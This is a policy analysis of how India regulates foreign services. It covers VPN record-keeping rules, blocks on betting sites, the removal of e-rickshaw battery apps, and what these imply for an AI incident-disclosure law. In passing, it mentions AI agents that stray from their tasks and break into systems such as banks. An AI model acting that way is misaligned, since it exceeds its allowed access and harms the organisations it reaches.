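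In November, with the consultation paper still unpublished, ministry sources told the Press Trust of India, in a report carried by Free Press Journal, that they preferred to let sector regulators take the lead. The telecoms regulator had just proposed that operators report serious AI incidents to it. The sources said critical sectors might need tighter rules, but "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". That is a good reason to leave repair deadlines and fallback plans to bank and telecoms regulators, but a much weaker objection to a disclosure duty for AI developers, because they cannot know in advance whether an agent that strays from its task will end up in a bank, a ministry or a diagnostic laboratory.

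## VPNs and services run from abroad: can Indian law reach them?

Most of the AI developers that a disclosure duty would cover are foreign, and Parliament can pass a law that applies to companies abroad but is impractical to enforce. MeitY already has this problem with virtual private networks (VPNs), services that encrypt a user's internet traffic and route it through a server elsewhere. Krishnan discussed VPNs and the AI law in the same conversation with reporters on 3 July. Kumar reports him saying that India has a registration system for VPN providers, but that many "do not register in India and offer services from elsewhere". Krishnan wanted "both technology solutions and legal solutions".

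According to Free Press Journal's *Indian govt orders removal of Chinese apps used to hack e-rickshaws*, he also said the requirement came "under certain guidelines" and the government's work on the problem had "just begun". He did not name the guidelines or the technology in the published quotations.

### The registration system

He was most likely referring to the Directions that CERT-In issued on 28 April 2022, which told VPN providers to "register the following accurate information" and keep it for at least five years (CERT-In, 2022). The information is about their customers, so "register" here means "record", and a provider could obey this clause without registering itself with the government.

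Krishnan may also have had in mind the clause in the Directions that makes companies give CERT-In a contact person. Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the new CERT-In Directions* notes that this duty covers any company serving users in India, even one with no physical presence there. Sending the agency a name and phone number is at least similar to registering. An article on Conventus Law, a legal news site, goes further and says that VPNs for the general public must "register themselves with CERT-In". The clause on VPNs does not require that, and the article probably confuses the duty to register customers with a duty to register the company.

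The difference between registering and keeping customer records matters for a new law. A VPN company could register without changing its product, but several companies decided in 2022 that they could not keep the required records without giving up the privacy they sold.

### Five years of customer records

The Internet Society (2022), an international non-profit, lists what a provider must keep on each customer:

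- the customer's name, with a validated address and contact numbers;
- the email address, internet address and time of registration;
- the internet addresses that the provider allotted to the customer;
- the dates of the service and the customer's reason for buying it;
- the customer's "ownership pattern", which makes sense mainly for companies.

The five years begin when the customer leaves. If a reporter cancelled a one-month subscription in October 2022, the provider would have to keep her details until October 2027.

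The list does not include the websites a customer visits, although some coverage suggests otherwise, such as TechRadar's *India weighs stricter VPN regulations to stop users from bypassing internet blocks*, which refers to "usage patterns". An investigator who already has a website's records could still use the allotted internet addresses to work out which customer visited it. The separate duty to keep system logs for 180 days might also cover some connection records.

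A company that runs its own VPN for its employees is exempt. After reports that all corporate VPNs were exempt, CERT-In explained that companies buying the service from an outside provider were not, according to iTnews Asia's *Indian VPN log rule applies to corporates, apart from individuals*. The Directions were due to take effect in late June 2022, but a later order from CERT-In (2022) gave small businesses, and providers that had to validate customers' details, until 25 September to comply.

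Business Standard's *ExpressVPN removes India-based servers, says Centre's rules 'overreaching'* reported that ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers in June and called the rules "overreaching". NordVPN, Surfshark and Proton VPN also removed theirs. According to Vision IAS's *India plans big move against VPN web privacy tools* (2026), these companies continued to serve Indian customers through servers in Singapore. They advertise that they keep no logs of what customers do, so keeping records on every customer for five years would have undermined their main selling point.

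It is unclear whether the companies broke the law by leaving. Vatsa (2026), in *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?*, describes the Directions as covering providers with servers in India, which would mean that the companies avoided them lawfully. A senior official took the opposite view in July 2026, saying that they had "simply refused to comply". Khaitan & Co reads the contact-person duty as depending on where the users are, which supports the official's view. The answer has made little practical difference to companies with no staff or property in India.

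### Evidence and privacy

Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, responded to the withdrawals on the government's behalf. He said the government had "zero tolerance" for anonymity as a cover for online crime, and that producing evidence for an investigation was an "unambiguous obligation", according to Business Standard's *Zero tolerance on anonymity as cover for online crime*.

If a thief in another state uses a VPN while emptying a pensioner's bank account in Lucknow, the bank's records show only the VPN server's internet address and the time. If the VPN provider kept records, the police could ask which customer had that address and perhaps find the thief within days. Otherwise, the investigation might stop there. ISAS's *India's new VPN rules*, a brief from a research institute in Singapore, explains that the Directions were also meant to deter hackers who use VPNs to attack government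 agencies and private firms. These are serious reasons to make providers keep records.

But the records would often help less than the minister implied. Many VPNs give the same internet address to a large number of customers at once, so the police might receive hundreds of names. A careful thief would also sign up with somebody else's identity, so the police could waste time on an innocent person.

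VPNs also prevent crime. SFLC.in argued in its comments on the Directions that VPNs protect people's data from theft and stop others from tracking them online. With a VPN, a sales manager on hotel Wi-Fi can send a client's contract without exposing it to whoever runs the network. Journalists can also use VPNs to protect their sources. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) warned that the Directions might force many providers to close their Indian operations or compromise their users' privacy. The Star's *India's new VPN rules spark fresh fears over online privacy* (2022) attributed the growth of VPNs in India partly to working from home and partly to the government's tighter control of the internet to curb dissent.

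The strongest security argument against the Directions is that hackers could steal the customer records that providers must keep, or providers could give them to officials who have no good reason to ask. When CERT-In told providers to keep these records, India had not yet passed its data protection Act. The Directions also cover every customer, although hardly any are suspects. A Business Standard column put the share of Indian internet users with a VPN at about 20 per cent in 2021, up from 3.3 per cent a year earlier. A sixfold rise in one year is suspiciously steep, even during a pandemic, but a much smaller share would still be tens of millions of people.

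The privacy argument for VPNs also has a weakness, because customers have to trust the VPN provider instead of the hotel or internet company. A dishonest provider could record everything and sell it, and few customers can check a promise to keep no logs. India could reasonably ask for independent audits of these promises. It could also let a court order a provider to start recording one suspect's connections, which would help the police without creating records on everyone else. Either measure would work only if Indian authorities could reach the provider.

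### Betting sites

The ministry took up the issue of VPNs again in spring 2026 because of gambling. In August 2025, Parliament had banned online games played for money, and the government applied the ban to prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where users bet on elections, cricket and other events. By 28 March 2026, the authorities had blocked 8,376 betting and gaming web addresses, more than 4,800 since the ban, according to Dentons Link Legal's *Data Privacy, AI, And Technology Newsletter* (2026).

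People kept using the sites through VPNs. On 22 April Krishnan called this "a slightly tricky issue", because VPNs also have legitimate uses and the government was still working out how to tell those from illegitimate ones. "It's a bit of a whack-a-mole situation," he said, according to IANS's *Centre mulls crackdown on prediction market apps* (2026). He added that the gaming Act applies to foreign platforms. India therefore has a legal claim against Polymarket, though this alone does not give officials anyone to arrest or any money to seize.

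Three days later MeitY sent an advisory to VPN providers and other intermediaries. TechRadar's *'VPNs must make reasonable efforts'* reports that the advisory named Polymarket and told them to make "reasonable efforts" not to host, store or permit access to the banned platforms. Dentons Link Legal adds that providers had to give authorised agencies any information they held that could help verify identities or investigate offences. Providers that failed to comply could lose safe harbour.

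The request to block particular sites is much easier to reconcile with privacy than the 2022 Directions are, because a VPN provider can block a site without recording who tried to visit it. The demand for information achieves less, since a company that keeps no logs has little to hand over. The threat to safe harbour is also weak against a company abroad, because somebody would still have to sue or prosecute it in India and then collect the penalty. The ministry's draft rule on binding advisories would give the notice more formal legal force but would not solve this enforcement problem.

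The government can also block the wrong service. On 1 May, exchange4media's *Policy Paradox* (2026) reported that MeitY had blocked an app from Gamban, a British company that helps people stop gambling, while foreign betting platforms kept operating in India. The ministry cited concerns about users' data, and Gamban asked it to lift the block.

### Plans for a VPN law

On the day Krishnan spoke, The Indian Express reported that officials were designing a law for VPNs, which is probably why reporters asked him about them. Vision IAS's summary says the law might require providers to open an office in India and hire compliance officers, as large social media companies must under the IT Rules. Local employees could go to prison if their company disobeyed. TechRadar reports that the law might also make providers liable when customers use VPNs to reach content the government has blocked.

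Officials wanted it partly because the government was blocking more. Its blocks also create customers for VPNs. When the government temporarily blocked the messaging app Telegram in June over exam fraud, Proton VPN reported a 120 per cent rise in daily registrations from India, according to Vision IAS. Proton VPN has an interest in publicising the figure, which does not show how many people signed up, but a rise is what one would expect.

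ExpressVPN's chief research officer, Pete Membrey, told TechRadar that the company would "evaluate when a proposal is published". By early December 2026 no draft had appeared. The 2022 withdrawals suggest how companies would respond to the reported plan. The threat of prison for local employees would give VPN companies a strong reason not to hire any, so the law might bind only providers that already had Indian staff and push their customers towards providers without any.

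Some local authorities acted against users instead. On 28 November, *За VPN теперь грозит тюрьма* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on VPN bans in parts of Kashmir, described restrictions on individuals, organisations, internet cafés and providers, with a risk of prison. The police can enforce such a ban because the users are local. But it treats a nurse protecting her bank password the same as a militant hiding from investigators, and enforcing it across India would mean inspecting people's phones on a scale that no court should accept.

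The issue also affected children's safety. Hindustan Times' *VPNs complicate social media bans for children, favour 'co-regulation' framework* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that an official of the national child-rights commission preferred "co-regulation", in which the state and companies jointly set and apply rules. The commission had consulted Meta, Google, ShareChat and Snapchat, and expected to release draft guidelines that month. All four companies do business in India, so officials can at least call them to meetings.

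### The battery apps

The government had more success that week with apps for e-rickshaws, the cheap electric three-wheelers that carry passengers in Delhi and many other cities. Owners can use these apps to check a battery's charge and temperature, but strangers were using them to disable vehicles on the road. Outlook Business' *Bluetooth app scam costs Delhi e-rickshaw drivers up to ₹200 daily* put the losses at 100 to 200 rupees a day for each driver, and some drivers said people had demanded money to restart their vehicles. The article's own figures don't support its claim that the shutdowns took nearly a quarter of drivers' weekly income, since drivers normally made about 800 rupees a day and the trouble had lasted four days. According to NDTV, though, one driver reportedly lost 400 to 500 rupees in one day.

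MeitY told Google and Apple to remove the apps from their stores. Kumar names three Chinese ones: BAT-BMS, Lossigy and "Epoch-i-ion". The last is properly called Epoch Li-ion, and its publisher, EDG Sales International, is American, according to Singh (2026) in *Blocked EV BMS Apps Trace Back To China*. Krishnan mentioned "a couple of apps" that had come to the ministry's notice the day before, while NDTV says the order covered seven. The ministry may have added to its list as it learned of similar apps.

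Officials could act through Google and Apple, which have offices, employees and a large business in India, without finding the developers in Shenzhen. Krishnan said the two apps he knew of were already gone. He said app stores had to exercise "due care" over potentially harmful apps, but did not name a legal provision. The government had used the same approach in July 2022, when it ordered both companies to remove the popular game BGMI (Firstpost, *Why Google and Apple removed BGMI from their respective app stores*, 2022). BGMI returned the following year after its South Korean publisher met the government's conditions. In January 2025 Apple and Google also removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after government orders.

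Removing the battery apps solved only part of the problem. Copies remained on people's phones, and the underlying fault was in the batteries, many of which had no password or other check on who controlled them. The removal also took away a useful tool for owners who wanted to monitor their batteries. About a week earlier, the government had proposed rules that would make manufacturers of connected vehicles manage cybersecurity risks. Such rules would protect e-rickshaw drivers better than another round of removals, provided they covered suppliers of cheap batteries as well as vehicle assemblers.

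### Four ways to put pressure on a foreign company

| Lever | Who has to act | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory local office | The foreign company | It can earn money from Indian customers without an office |
| Removal from app stores | Google and Apple | People already have the app, or the service does not need one |
| Payment restrictions | Indian banks and payment companies | The service is free, or customers pay in cryptocurrency |
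| Blocking under section 69A of the IT Act | Indian internet providers | People use VPNs, or the company's offence is not a ground for blocking |

Officials like requiring a local office because it gives them someone to question, fine or arrest. But they need other ways to enforce that requirement. If a company refuses to open an office and has no property in India, the government can only threaten to cut it off from its Indian customers. That threat works if the company needs the Indian market and would lose most of it.

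Payment restrictions can hurt a company that depends on subscriptions. They work less well against gambling because, according to the April advisory, users were converting rupees into stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. They have no effect on a free service.

An imperfect block can still destroy a company's business in a country. India blocked TikTok in 2020, when it had perhaps 200 million Indian users, and although some people still found ways to watch it, the company lost its audience and advertisers there. VPNs are harder to block without wider damage, because companies use the same kind of connection for their own staff. Section 69A also does not include failure to open an office among its grounds for blocking, so the ministry would need Parliament to authorise blocking providers for that reason alone.

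### How far this applies to AI

VPN companies are unusually hard to regulate, since many of their customers choose them because they are hard for the authorities to reach. Few people buy an AI model for that reason. The largest American developers want contracts with Indian banks, hospitals and software companies, which are subject to Indian law. Even if a developer kept its servers abroad, the RBI could tell banks not to use its model unless the developer had agreed to report break-ins by its agents.

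OpenAI has already had to defend itself in courts in Delhi and Calcutta, and Meta and Google agreed to remove posts in Gadkari's case. A duty to disclose incidents would therefore probably work against the big developers, as long as complying cost them much less than leaving India. The government would have to be careful about threatening to block them, however. Blocking a betting site does the public very little harm, but developers would know that blocking a model used by thousands of Indian companies would hurt those companies at once.

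The comparison with VPNs is much closer for small foreign services, such as a website that makes sexual deepfakes and has no Indian employees. An AI Act could make the website's conduct illegal, but officials would still depend on app stores, banks and internet providers to enforce the law. The Act could help by stating when these businesses must act, who can order them to, and how a company like Gamban can appeal against a mistake.

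None of these measures has much effect on a model that people can download and run on their own computers, because there is no account to close, payment to stop or service to block. The law may still be able to limit the harm, as with the e-rickshaws. India could not control everyone who had a battery app, but it could require batteries that reject commands from unauthorised users. Similarly, it can require Indian banks to repair the flaws that a downloaded model might find, and Indian platforms to remove the deepfakes it makes.
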